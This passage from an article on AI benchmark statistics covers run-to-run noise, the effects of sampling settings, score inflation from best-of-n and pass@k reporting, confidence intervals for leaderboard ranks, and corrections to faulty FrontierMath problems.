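The paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, but the upper figure can't be right for AIME. If attempts at different problems are independent, the standard deviation of a score on 30 problems is at most 9.1 points, reached when the model has a 50% chance of solving each one. The 15 points are probably the gap between high and low runs. In the paper's later results, with ten runs per model, the standard deviations on AIME 2024 are mostly between 4 and 7 points for models that score above 20%,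 and the highest is 8.9.

With a standard deviation of 5 points, two runs of the same model will differ by three or more problems about a quarter of the time. Scores vary less on the much larger MATH500. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, had a standard deviation of 4.8 points on AIME 2024 and 0.3 on MATH500, although the MATH500 figure comes from only three runs.

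Several groups had reported improving this model by training it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The OpenRS project had claimed gains of 10% to 15% on AIME and two other tests. Over ten runs each on AIME 2024, the three OpenRS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, compared with 28.7% for the original. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement from OpenRS. Of the models trained this way from the same original, only DeepScaleR improved clearly across the tests.

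However, one of their charts uses too strict a test. It compares the improvements with the spread of the original model's single runs, and they conclude from it that the newer methods do not significantly outperform that model. An average of ten runs varies much less than a single run. DeepScaleR's average of 37.0% is within the range of scores the original model might get in one run, but the 8.3-point gap between the two models' averages is about three standard errors, counting only run-to-run noise.

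Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, measured the noise in another 1.5-billion-parameter model more precisely. They collected 128 answers to each AIME 2024 problem and divided them into 16 sets of eight runs. The sets' average scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points, which implies about 5.7 points for single runs.

Many of the early measurements use small open models because they are cheap to run hundreds of times. The larger commercial models of early 2025 varied about as much. Across 50 runs on AIME 2025, the standard deviation was 5.7 points for OpenAI's o1, 4.9 for its o3-mini at the high reasoning setting, and 5.8 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two five-run averages for the same model could still differ by as much as 5 to 10 points.

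### Agents on 500 tasks and on 32

Bjarnason and colleagues tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub. To solve a problem, an agent has to change the code so that automatic tests pass. The researchers combined each of three open models with each of two scaffolds (the software that lets a model run commands and see the results) and tested each combination at two temperatures. They ran each of the 12 set-ups ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

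The highest and lowest of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up, and the standard deviations were between 0.7 and 1.8 points. These numbers are small because the test is large. If smaller tests had the same mix of easy, hard and uncertain tasks, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks would become about 4 points on 66 tasks and 6 points on 30. The standard deviations in the AIME experiments were close to this.

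Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation in the agents' scores between runs, although many people expect it to eliminate this variation. In the six comparisons, the standard deviation stayed the same or rose, for example from 0.7 to 1.2 points for Qwen3-32B on the simpler scaffold. With only ten runs, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance, so these results do not show that temperature zero makes scores more variable.

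In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on the open model GLM-5.1 five times on a much smaller test. The test pairs each of 16 coding scenarios with a neutral simulated user and a rude one, making 32 tasks. The agent passed 15 tasks in all five runs, failed one in all five, and had mixed results on the other 16.

Podivilov and colleagues describe the benchmark as stable because its overall index had a standard deviation of 0.94 points out of 100. That index averages the pass rate with five scores from an AI judge, so changes in the pass rate have less effect on it. The counts for individual tasks imply that the pass rate alone has a standard deviation of about 6 points, or two tasks, from run to run.

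The table puts these results side by side. The last column compares run noise with the total random error of a single run's score, which also includes problem-sampling noise.

| Model | Test and number of problems | Runs | Average score | Standard deviation of one run | Run noise as a share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | AIME 2024, 30 | 10 | 28.7% | 4.8 points | 35% |
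| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | AIME 2025, 30 | 50 | 53% | 5.8 points | 40% |
| o1 | AIME 2025, 30 | 50 | 71.4% | 5.7 points | 50% |
| o3-mini (high) | AIME 2025, 30 | 50 | 82.5% | 4.9 points | 50% |
| GLM-5.1 | AgentLens, 32 | 5 | 72.5% | 6.3 points | 65% |
| GPT-5 Pro | FrontierMath Tier 4, 48 | 2 | 12.5% | 2.9 points | 40% |
| DeepSWE-preview | SWE-bench Verified, 500 | 10 | 34.4% | 1.5 points | 50% |
| Devstral-2 | SWE-bench Verified, 500 | 10 | 63.5% | 1.1 points | 25% |

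The shares are approximate, especially for GPT-5 Pro, but they show no sign that stronger models vary much less from run to run at a given accuracy. Opus 5.5, a current model, seems to fit this pattern too. If Snorkel AI's margin of ±3.1 points for it on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a 95% interval based on five attempts per task, one run has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, and run-to-run noise makes up about 35% of total variance.

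These figures are uncertain partly because researchers usually calculate them as the standard deviation of a few overall scores. Wang shows that measuring how often the results change on each question, then combining those measurements, gives a far better estimate. In a simulation with 100 coin-flip questions and five runs, the usual estimate had about 500 times the variance of the per-question estimate. OpenR1's standard deviation of 8.9 points on AIME 2024, the highest in the ten-run results of Hochlehnert and colleagues, is close to the theoretical maximum, so it may partly reflect an unusually spread-out set of ten scores.

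### Settings that change the average

Temperature, top-p and token limits also affect a model's average score. Repeating the runs can't correct for this because every run uses the same settings.

Hochlehnert and colleagues tried 11 temperatures from 0 to 1 and found that a model's average score could change by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures tended to give better but less stable scores. Changing top-p over the same range moved the averages by up to 8 points, and higher values generally improved scores without making them less stable.

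Some of those differences come from run-to-run noise that averaging doesn't remove. If single AIME runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, ten-run averages have a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The highest and lowest of 11 such averages would typically be about 5 points apart even if the setting had no effect. The 15-point change with temperature is too large to be noise alone, but the 8-point change with top-p may be mostly noise, especially since it is the largest top-p change across nine models and three tests.

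The effect of temperature also depends on the model. In the experiment on SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at zero on the same scaffold. Devstral-2, an open coding model from Mistral, scored 63.5% at its recommended temperature of 0.2 and 63.8% at zero. A leaderboard that ran every model at temperature zero would therefore have lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points and left Devstral-2's almost unchanged.

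A low token limit can lower a score by as much, because a model that runs out of tokens usually hasn't given an answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 with a 32,768-token limit in tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Xu and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens for reasoning and reported 17.5% for the same model, though other settings may also have differed. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) changed only the limit in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*. Lowering it from 4,608 to 3,072 tokens reduced a small Qwen model's score on 83 AMC problems from 66.0% to 57.3%.

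Models trained to follow instructions also did worse when Hochlehnert and colleagues left out the standard formatting that marks where a user's message begins and ends. Differences between evaluation programs were harder to establish. The model S1.1-7B scored 22.2% on AIME 2024 with one program and 17.7% with another, but each figure is an average of three runs, and run noise could explain the gap. (Hardware can also affect scores.)

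Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best settings for each model and then keeping them fixed across tests. This is fairer than using one temperature for every model, as long as the tuning uses different problems from the final test. An evaluator who tries 11 temperatures on the same 30 problems and reports the best ten-run average will overstate the score by about 2.5 points, even when temperature makes no difference.

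### How reporting the best of several attempts inflates a score

Choosing the best of several runs also raises a score, even when the settings stay the same. On a 30-problem test where one run has a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of two runs is on average about 3 points above the model's true average, the best of five about 6, and the best of ten about 8. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% over ten runs on the more elaborate scaffold, and its best run reached 26.4%. A developer who published only that run would be reporting a real result, but customers should not expect to reproduce it.

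Developers can get a similar boost without meaning to. During training they save many versions of a model, and if they test each one on the same 30 problems and keep the highest scorer, some of its lead will be luck.

Counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds raises a score more than picking the best run does. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. GPT-5 Pro scored 12.5% on each of two Tier 4 runs, so picking the better run would not have raised its score, but its pass@2 was 17%.

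The gap grows with more attempts. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the SWE-bench tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. That last figure matters more to a user who needs the agent to work every time.

Pass@k can also be noisier than an average over the same attempts. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, pass@1 averaged 27.7% across sets of eight runs, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points, while pass@8 averaged 56.5% with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. Eight attempts give a fairly detailed estimate of the average success rate on a problem, but pass@8 reduces them to a single yes or no. In their main results, the same model scored 63.3% and 56.7% on pass@8 with two different instructions. The gap is two problems, which is well within the noise, and the pass@1 scores were identical.

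A majority vote is different because the model still submits one answer, the one it reached most often. Gkountouras and colleagues gave a small Qwen model 64 attempts at each of 83 AMC problems. It was right on 66.0% of attempts, its most common answer was right on 84.3% of problems, and at least one answer was right on 86.7%. All three figures describe the same attempts, so a chart that compares one model's majority vote with another's pass@1 can show an 18-point lead even when the two models perform equally well.

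Pass@k is a reasonable measure when a reliable checker can pick out the correct attempt. Wang imagines one model that solves every problem 10% of the time and another that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. The second leads on pass@1, by 50% to 10%. With enough attempts and a checker, the first would solve everything, while the second would stay at 50%. Lean provides such a checker for the proofs in FrontierMath Erdős, but a mathematician with an unsolved Tier 4-style question has no answer key for picking out the correct attempt.

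### What extra runs can buy

Averaging gives every attempt equal weight, so it reduces run noise without inflating the score. It helps a comparison more when run noise is large relative to problem-sampling noise. Wang compared the two kinds of noise across many benchmarks.

The method, called all-pairs comparison, makes paired comparisons between all models, except pairs so far apart that their order is obvious. Where there are several answers per question, it also separates the two kinds of noise. For MATH500, the data include about 1,000 answers from each model to each question.

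In most of these comparisons, run noise was larger than problem-sampling noise at temperatures from 0.7 to 1. Wang's explanation is that developers train language models on similar data with similar methods, so models of similar ability tend to do poorly on the same questions. Pairing cancels the noise that comes from this shared difficulty.

One exception was CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Run noise was larger than problem-sampling noise at temperature 0.8 but smaller at 0.2. The total noise was about the same at both temperatures, as Miller's argument about lowering the temperature implies. Some Llama models were also exceptions because they gave unusually repetitive answers, which Wang attributes to faulty settings.

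Run noise exceeds the noise from problem sampling by the most when the two models are closely related. Wang compared two training methods that started from the same model on SWE-bench Verified and found that the standard error from run noise was about six times that from problem sampling. With one answer per question, the better method led by 1.7 standard errors, which isn't statistically significant. Averaging the answers from five successive saved versions raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors.

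The table applies the variance formula to four cases to show how much larger the test would have to be for a single run to give the same precision as repeated runs.

| What is measured | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model's score, with run noise 40% of the variance | 1.4 times | 1.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |
| Gap between two models, with equal standard errors from both sources | 1.5 times | 1.7 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
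| Gap between two models, with run noise's standard error twice as large | 2.1 times | 2.8 times | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| Gap between two close relatives, with run noise's standard error six times as large | 2.8 times | 4.5 times | 8 times | 37 times |

When two models come from different companies, the first few runs of each are usually worthwhile. Three runs can help as much as doubling the number of problems, and nobody has to write or check new ones. After about five, each additional run adds little unless the models are very similar. A researcher comparing two versions of one model has good reason to run each dozens of times.

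Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests. Ten runs are easy with a small model and 30 AIME problems, but ten runs of GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős would cost about $200,000, at roughly $20,000 per run.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs it takes to detect a given improvement with 80% power. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, detecting a true gain of 2 points takes nine runs per agent, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes 36. On a test with 66 tasks and the same mix of difficulty, detecting the 2-point gain would take about 67 runs. These calculations include only the variation between runs, so even 67 runs would show only that one agent is better on those 66 tasks.

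Gkountouras and colleagues gave a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters 32 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, then repeated the whole evaluation twice with new seeds. The three average scores were 32.5%, 33.5% and 34.0%. Across this model and two versions with further training, the standard deviation of a 32-run average was between 0.7 and 1.2 points, compared with about 5 points for a single run.

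When Gkountouras and colleagues allowed for the choice of problems, their 95% intervals for the difference between two models on 30 AIME problems were still about 5 to 15 points wide. The widest ran from 5.3 to 19.8 points, in a comparison where the trained version led the original by 12.1. Run noise accounts for only about 15% of the variance in that comparison, so thousands more attempts at the same problems would hardly narrow the interval. In the narrowest intervals, which compare closely related versions, run noise may still account for most of the variance that remains after 32 runs.

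They also compared a version trained on AMC problems with the original on two years of AIME, with each model making 32 attempts at every problem. The trained version led by 7.0 points on the 2024 problems, with an interval from 3.3 to 11.0. On the 2025 problems it led by 2.5 points, and the interval, from −1.9 to 6.8, included zero. Combining the two sets gave a lead of 4.7 points and an interval from 2.0 to 7.7, narrower than either year's alone.

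## Reanalyses of leaderboards: confidence intervals for ranks

A model's rank depends on every other model's score as well as its own, so an error bar on its score doesn't show how secure its rank is. Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, uses the votes to score each model. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, analysed votes on 45 models, mostly from 2025. The 95% intervals for the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 were about equally wide, at 13 and 14 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 44 points ahead of the next model, and its rank interval, the range of places consistent with the votes, included only first place. GPT-4.1 had eight other models within seven points of it, and its rank interval ran from 9th to 20th.

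Two models' scores can differ significantly even if their 95% error bars overlap, though many readers assume otherwise. If each score has a standard error of s, the bars stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds 3.92s. A gap of 2.77s is already significant if the models took separate tests, and 1.96s is enough if they took the same test and their results had a correlation of 0.5. On 41 problems with scores near 50%, the bars overlap until the gap reaches about 31 points, but a paired comparison with that correlation needs a gap of only about 15.

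In *MathArena*'results from four contests with 130 problems in total, the score intervals of GPT-5 (88.9% to 93.7%) and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (85.7% to 90.9%) overlap. The paired test still put DeepSeek's best possible rank at second, which implies that GPT-5 was significantly better.

*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) avoids the problem by building a confidence interval for the difference between each pair of models. If the interval contains zero, the pair's order is unresolved.

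### Building a rank interval

The usual way to build a confidence interval for a model's rank is to test every pair of models for a significant difference, preferably by comparing their results problem by problem on the same benchmark. These tests need a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of pairs. A model's best possible rank is then one plus the number of models significantly better than it, and its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse.

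The table applies this to six invented models that attempted each of 41 problems once, the number of problems in the private set of FrontierMath Tier 4. For illustration, the fourth column omits the correction and counts any gap of seven or more problems as significant.

| Model | Solved | 95% interval for the score | Possible places if a gap of seven is significant | Possible places after correcting for 15 pairs, at best |
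|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 74–95% | 1–4 | 1–5 |
| B | 34 | 69–91% | 1–5 | 1–5 |
| C | 33 | 66–90% | 1–5 | 1–5 |
| D | 31 | 61–86% | 1–5 | 1–5 |
| E | 28 | 53–80% | 2–5 | 1–6 |
| F | 20 | 34–64% | 6 | 5–6 |

Model A is significantly better than E and F, with a lead of at least seven problems over each, so its worst possible rank is fourth of six. B leads E by only six problems, which is not a significant difference, so only F is significantly worse than B, and B could rank as low as fifth. No model is significantly better than A, B, C or D, so any of those four could be first. E has one model significantly above it and one significantly below, so it could rank anywhere from second to fifth. F is at least eight problems behind every other model, so it is last, and it is the only model whose rank is settled.

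Counting a gap of seven problems as significant is already generous, because in an exact paired test it is significant only if the two models' results differ on nine or fewer problems.

### Correcting for every pair

Six models make 15 pairs. If all six were equally good and an evaluator tested each pair at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be about a third. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a difference between two models counts as significant only if its p-value is at most 0.0033.

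This threshold is hard to meet on a test with dozens of problems. If one model solves all n discordant problems (those that only one of the two models solves), the p-value is 2/2^n. Nine such problems give 0.0039, which narrowly misses the threshold, and ten give 0.002, which meets it. The leader therefore needs at least ten, which is a lead of 24 percentage points on 41 problems. If the trailing model solves one problem that the leader misses, the leader must solve 13 that the trailing model misses.

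Most of the reanalyses use Holm's correction, which is slightly more lenient than Bonferroni's. For six models, which form 15 pairs, it tests the smallest p-value against 5% divided by 15, the next smallest against 5% divided by 14, and so on until one fails. After three pairs have passed, the smallest lead that can be significant drops from ten problems to nine.

The last column of the table shows the effect on the invented models. The eight-problem gaps between A and E and between E and F are not significant under either correction. F can still be significantly worse than each of the top four, depending on which problems each model solved. But even if all four of those gaps are significant, E could rank anywhere from first to last, and F is no longer clearly last.

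The minimum number of one-sided problems rises slowly as a leaderboard grows. Twenty models make 190 pairs, which raises the minimum to 13 problems, or 32 points on a 41-problem test and 20 points on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0. The minimum is lower for narrower questions. Ranking one particular model out of six requires only the five comparisons that involve it, so eight one-sided problems are enough. Statisticians call a confidence interval for a single model's rank a marginal interval, and it is valid for a model chosen before seeing the results. A reader who looks at the table first and then asks about the winner needs simultaneous intervals, which hold for all the models at once and are wider.

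Correcting for multiple comparisons can also separate fewer models than the error bars suggest. In the Arena data, the score intervals of GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model in ninth place didn't overlap, but GPT-4.1's rank interval still began at ninth because the correction covered 44 comparisons, including this one.

When each model makes several attempts, an evaluator can average them within each problem and test the differences between the models' averages. The usual test randomly flips the signs of those differences to see how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one. Its smallest possible p-value follows the same formula, so the models must still differ on at least ten problems. This requirement is easier to meet with several attempts because the averages are less often exactly equal.

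### Leaderboards with thousands of questions

Most published reanalyses concern tests hundreds of times larger than AIME or Tier 4, and they still find neighbours that can't be separated.

Kotawala compared five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on Hugging Face. Of the 40 pairwise comparisons, 11 were unresolved, meaning that the test had too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. All seven gaps of two points or less were unresolved, as were four of the ten between two and five points. All 23 larger gaps were resolved. Correcting for 40 comparisons raised the unresolved count to 14.

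This standard is stricter than statistical significance, so the counts look worse than counts of failed significance tests would. For example, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B were 0.46 points apart on HellaSwag, which has 10,042 questions about how everyday situations continue. The ordinary version of the paired test gave a p-value of 0.049, just significant, and the exact version gave 0.054. But by this standard, HellaSwag has only about half the questions needed to resolve a gap of that size.

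Kotawala then compared the nine pairs of adjacent models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 12,032 questions. Four pairs were unresolved, and accounting for the questions' grouping into 14 subjects raised that to six. The fourth and fifth models were 6.6 points apart, a gap that 432 independent questions would be enough to detect. But much of the gap came from particular subjects, and accounting for that raised the number of questions needed to 13,621, more than the test has. Under the other groupings Kotawala tried, the number of unresolved pairs ranged from five to all nine.

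The correction also depends on which models the leaderboard is taken to compare. Kotawala's count of four doesn't change after a correction for the nine neighbouring pairs. If the correction covered all 45 pairs among the ten models, the figures imply that the difference between the fifth and sixth models would also become unresolved, though narrowly.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) introduced software for such checks and applied it to nine models' published scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not significant, including the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Without the correction, all three would have been significant at the 5% level, with p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03.

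Only the models' average scores were public, so Chandrahas had to treat the models as if they had taken separate tests. A paired analysis would have more power, so Chandrahas concludes that three is an upper bound on the number of gaps that are not significant. If the models' results had a correlation of 0.5, all eight gaps would probably be significant. But this assumes that the questions are independent, and grouping them by subject could make some gaps non-significant again, as it did on MMLU-Pro.

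*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) shows the effect of grouping most clearly. Neuhof and Benjamini used results for 15 models on MMLU, with 100 questions sampled from each of the 57 subjects and 100 different wordings of the instructions, for a total of 570,000 answers per model. When they treated each answer or each wording as an independent observation, every model's confidence interval contained only one rank. When they treated each subject as one observation, the intervals overlapped, and three of them included fourth place.

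The average gap between any two models is the same in all three analyses, which differ only in the assumed source of uncertainty. The first analysis covers only these particular questions and wordings, while the third allows for other subjects the test might have included. Neuhof and Benjamini also repeated the analysis by wording with only 57 wordings, and the ranks stayed settled. The wider intervals therefore come from real differences between subjects, not from having fewer observations.

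They also tried counting one model as better only if it led by more than two points, reasoning that smaller differences rarely matter in practice. The intervals then overlapped in all three analyses. A very large test can establish an order among models whose differences are too small to be useful.

### From thousands of questions to dozens

For two models near 50% with a correlation of 0.5, the smallest gap detectable with 80% power is about 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions, if the questions are independent, and about 22 points on 41 problems. Neighbours on MMLU-Pro are often less than two points apart, so a 41-problem test of the same ten models would leave the order of practically all of them unresolved.

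In the reanalysis, each MMLU subject is like a separate benchmark of 100 questions. Neuhof and Benjamini found almost no significant differences among the 15 models on virology. They classed a subject as uninformative if at least 14 of the 15 models could have been in the top three, and 27 of the 57 subjects were uninformative. Some other subjects, such as clinical knowledge, did separate the models into distinct groups, so 100 questions can be enough when models are far enough apart. The scores were averages over 100 wordings, which removes much of the noise that a single run would have.

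Models also rank differently from subject to subject, and pooling the subjects into one ranking hides this. In their other paper, Neuhof and Benjamini compute a rank interval for each model on each subject, then a prediction interval for the model's rank on a subject that isn't in the test. The prediction interval runs from about the first quartile of the best ranks in the model's subject intervals to about the third quartile of the worst ranks.

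The prediction intervals were built from 47 MMLU subjects and tested on the other ten. Llama-3-70B-Instruct stayed near the top, while the other models' ranks varied widely from subject to subject. The chosen settings guarantee only that an interval will contain the model's true rank at least 45% of the time, and a stronger guarantee would make the intervals wider. More questions per subject can narrow the rank intervals but can't remove real variation between subjects, so the prediction intervals may stay wide however many questions are added.

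The paper also shows that bootstrap intervals for ranks can be unreliable when models are tied. In simulations with true ties, 95% bootstrap intervals included all the places shared by tied models on average only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals built from corrected pairwise tests. This is relevant to frontier leaderboards because one would expect ties or near-ties at the top.

### Leaderboards that keep changing

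All of these intervals assume that evaluators calculate them once, after a number of questions fixed in advance. In practice, evaluators often check results as they arrive and stop when the order seems clear. This makes them more likely to publish a false difference, because each check is another chance for one to appear.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally good models on 2,000 questions. When they calculated ordinary 95% rank intervals once, with Holm's correction, at least one interval was wrong in about 3% of runs. When they recalculated the intervals at 200 points during each run, at least one was wrong at some point in 30% of runs with the exact paired test and 51% with the approximate one.

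Their alternative starts with a list of every possible ordering of the models, including ties. There are 13 orderings of three models and 545,835 of eight. For each pair, the method tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit and bets on each question that the first model will outscore the second. If the first model isn't really better, the bets are fair at best, so the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The method discards an ordering once the gamblers whose bets would be fair at best under that ordering average 20 units, and it reports only what all the remaining orderings agree on. In the same simulation, it made an error in 1.6% of runs.

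Khosravi and Huo also ran the method on public results for 395 models. Among the twenty highest-scoring models on MMLU, it had established the order of half the pairs after half the questions. On ARC-Challenge, a science test less than a tenth as large, it had established almost none by the halfway point. In both cases the method was predicting the order on the full benchmark, which is known exactly once every question has been answered. Predicting the order on new questions is harder.

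The method can save money when a coarse ranking is enough. Identifying the top three of the 395 models on MMLU took 6.2% of the full evaluation, because most models were far from the cutoff and their evaluation could stop early.

Its protection makes differences harder to establish on a very small test, though. With the default bets, and for claims about problems beyond the test, showing that one of two models is better takes at least 13 discordant problems, all in that model's favour. An ordinary paired test, planned in advance, needs six.

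Khosravi and Huo require a fixed list of models and name later additions as a limitation, but most frontier leaderboards keep adding models. On a test like Tier 4, the problems stay the same while new models arrive every few weeks, and each new model is compared with every model already there. Ten models make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so a lead that was significant after correction for multiple comparisons may later lose significance, even though neither model's answers have changed.

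### Firm tiers and uncertain neighbours

*MathArena* defends small tests on the grounds that organisers have long used small contests to rank people. Its 95% rank intervals over the four contests put GPT-5 between first and fourth, Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4 between first and fifth, GPT OSS 120B between first and seventh, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 12th and 17th. The paper concludes that the contests can reliably separate most models.

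The conclusion is fair for models that are far apart. *MathArena* also reports correlations above 80% between the rankings from AIME and two other contests, HMMT and CMIMC, as evidence that one contest is representative. But a correlation across a wide range of models mostly reflects the distance between strong and weak ones. The top model still varied by contest. GPT-5 came first on AIME and CMIMC, Grok 4 on HMMT, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on BRUMO, though DeepSeek was only sixth on CMIMC.

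*MathArena* computes its error bars as if four attempts at each of 130 problems were 520 independent answers, so the bars are also too short for claims about other problems. If a model always gave the same answer to a problem, its bars would need to be twice as long.

On a still smaller test, 20 programming problems from the website Project Euler, six models fell into two groups. GPT-5, Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast and o4-mini scored between 44% and 55% and could not be fully ordered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 16% and 13%, and each had a rank interval of 5–6. Twenty problems were enough to separate the groups because the gap between them was more than 27 points.

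Khosravi and Huo found the same contrast on MMLU. Halfway through the test, their method had established the order of 91% of the pairs among twenty models spread across the leaderboard, compared with 50% of the pairs among the top twenty.

A leaderboard could publish tiers, but they need careful reading because "not significantly different" isn't transitive. In the invented example, before correction, A isn't significantly different from D, nor D from E, yet A is significantly better than E. Khosravi and Huo put a model in the second tier if at least one model is established as better than it, in the third if there is a chain of two above it, and so on. A to D would be in the first tier, E in the second and F in the third. E's place in the second tier shows that it isn't truly first, but not that it is worse than B, C or D.

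*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper from the *MathArena* team, covers the team's smallest tests, proof contests with six to 12 problems. It accepts them only as a measure of the field's overall progress, not as a reliable way to compare models. The best model available before the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad scored just under 5% on it, and GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% on the 2026 contest. Noise on six problems can't plausibly explain a gain that large, but it could explain GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.4 on the 2026 contest, where GPT-5.5 scored 98.2%.

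The paper is less careful when it says that GPT-5.5 ranks first on all its benchmarks. On ArXivLean, a set of 41 research-level theorems, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 tied at 17.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was one problem behind at 14.6%.

*KACE* (2026) is a good example of how to report results on small tests. It describes a method for choosing the background material a language model receives with a mathematics problem, and compares it with several alternatives on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. The new method scored highest, but after testing the differences problem by problem, the paper claims only "the ordering" and "no statistical significance".

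### Choosing the top score anyway

A company that needs one model can't wait for a statistically significant result. If two models cost the same and the company knows nothing else about them, the one with the higher score is the better choice, however small the lead.

The average loss from following the ranking is also limited. Suppose the gap between two models' scores on a 41-problem test has a standard error of 7.8 points. If one model is truly better by 10 points, the weaker one will score higher about 10% of the time, so a user who follows the ranking loses an average of one point compared with someone who always picks the better model. If the true difference is two points, the ranking is wrong about 40% of the time, but the average loss is only 0.8 points. The average loss is greatest, at about 1.3 points, when the true difference is around six. Choosing by coin toss would lose half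 the true difference on average, or five points when the difference is 10.

This defence justifies picking a model on a 60% chance of being right, but not announcing that the model is better or that its developer leads the field. It also depends on the test resembling the user's work and on the models costing the same. In *MathArena*'s results, GPT-5 averaged 91.3% at a cost of $4.83 per contest, and Grok 4 Fast averaged 90.6% at $0.18. Either could have been first, and a user with many problems to solve would have had good reason to choose Grok 4 Fast despite its second place.

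## Audits of tests: faulty questions, hardware settings and unequal access

Confidence intervals and rank intervals account for chance, but not for errors in the answer key or differences in the tests and conditions each model was given. Audits of several well-known benchmarks have found both kinds of problem.

Noise in a score averages out as evaluators add runs or problems, but bias remains because it pushes the score the same way every time. If the answer key has a wrong entry, a model that solves that problem loses the point in every run, and averaging a thousand runs gives a precise but wrong score. Evaluators can't detect the error from the confidence interval, because they calculate the interval from the same faulty marks.

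One faulty question is worth 2.5 percentage points on a 40-question test and 0.025 points on a 4,000-question test. Larger tests usually contain more faults, but much of their effect on the gap between two models cancels out. If 40 of the 4,000 questions are faulty, some will lower one model's score and others will lower the other's. When a 40-question test has a single faulty question, no other fault can offset it, and many leads at the top of small leaderboards are only one or two questions.

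Errors from faulty questions don't cancel out if they all disadvantage the same models. A problem with a wrong answer key gives every model zero, which lowers the scores of the strongest models most, since they would have solved it most often. If 40% of a test's problems were like this, a true gap of 20 points would show up as about 12, however large the test. Such problems also reduce statistical power, so a 48-problem test with 18 of them can separate models no better than a 30-problem test.

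### Errors in 42% of FrontierMath

In January 2026, while testing GPT-5.2 Pro on the first version of FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI found faults in two of the 48 private problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records the repairs. One fault was in the grading program, so Epoch could re-mark old answers. GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, and GPT-5.2 at its medium, high and extra-high reasoning settings each gained a point. The other fault was in a problem's wording. Epoch corrected the wording and gave the problem again to every model that had scored above 10%. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at the high setting solved it.

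Each problem was worth 2.1 percentage points. The repairs raised GPT-5.2's score by two problems at the high setting and by one at the extra-high setting, so the gap between the two settings changed by one problem. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had trailed GPT-5 Pro by one problem and was not among the models that gained, so the corrected grader apparently doubled GPT-5 Pro's lead to two problems.

Evaluators tend to find faults like these when they examine a new model's wrong answers. If they corrected only that model's score, each correction would favour the newest model. Epoch mostly avoided this by re-marking older runs, although models below the 10% cut-off were not retested on the reworded problem.

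Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of 48 problems, or 31%, against a previous best of 19%. Two faulty problems could not explain a jump of that size. In May 2026, however, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. Human reviewers then checked the dataset.

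Epoch AI released the corrected version on 12 June and now puts the share of faulty problems at 42% (147 of 350). It corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed seven, leaving 43. In the easier Tiers 1–3, it corrected 123 of the 300 problems and removed five, leaving 295.

Epoch's changelog doesn't compare scores or rankings before and after the update, but the problem counts give a range for how much the repairs alone could have changed a score. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of the 48 private problems on the old version, or 38%. All seven removed problems came from the private set, which shrank to 41. If none of the 18 problems it solved was faulty, GPT-5.4 Pro would score at least 44% on the new version, and as much as 73% if it also solved all 12 corrected problems. Anthropic's Fable 5 later scored 88% on the new version. On that assumption, the repairs could account for 6 to 36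 of the 50 points between the two published scores.

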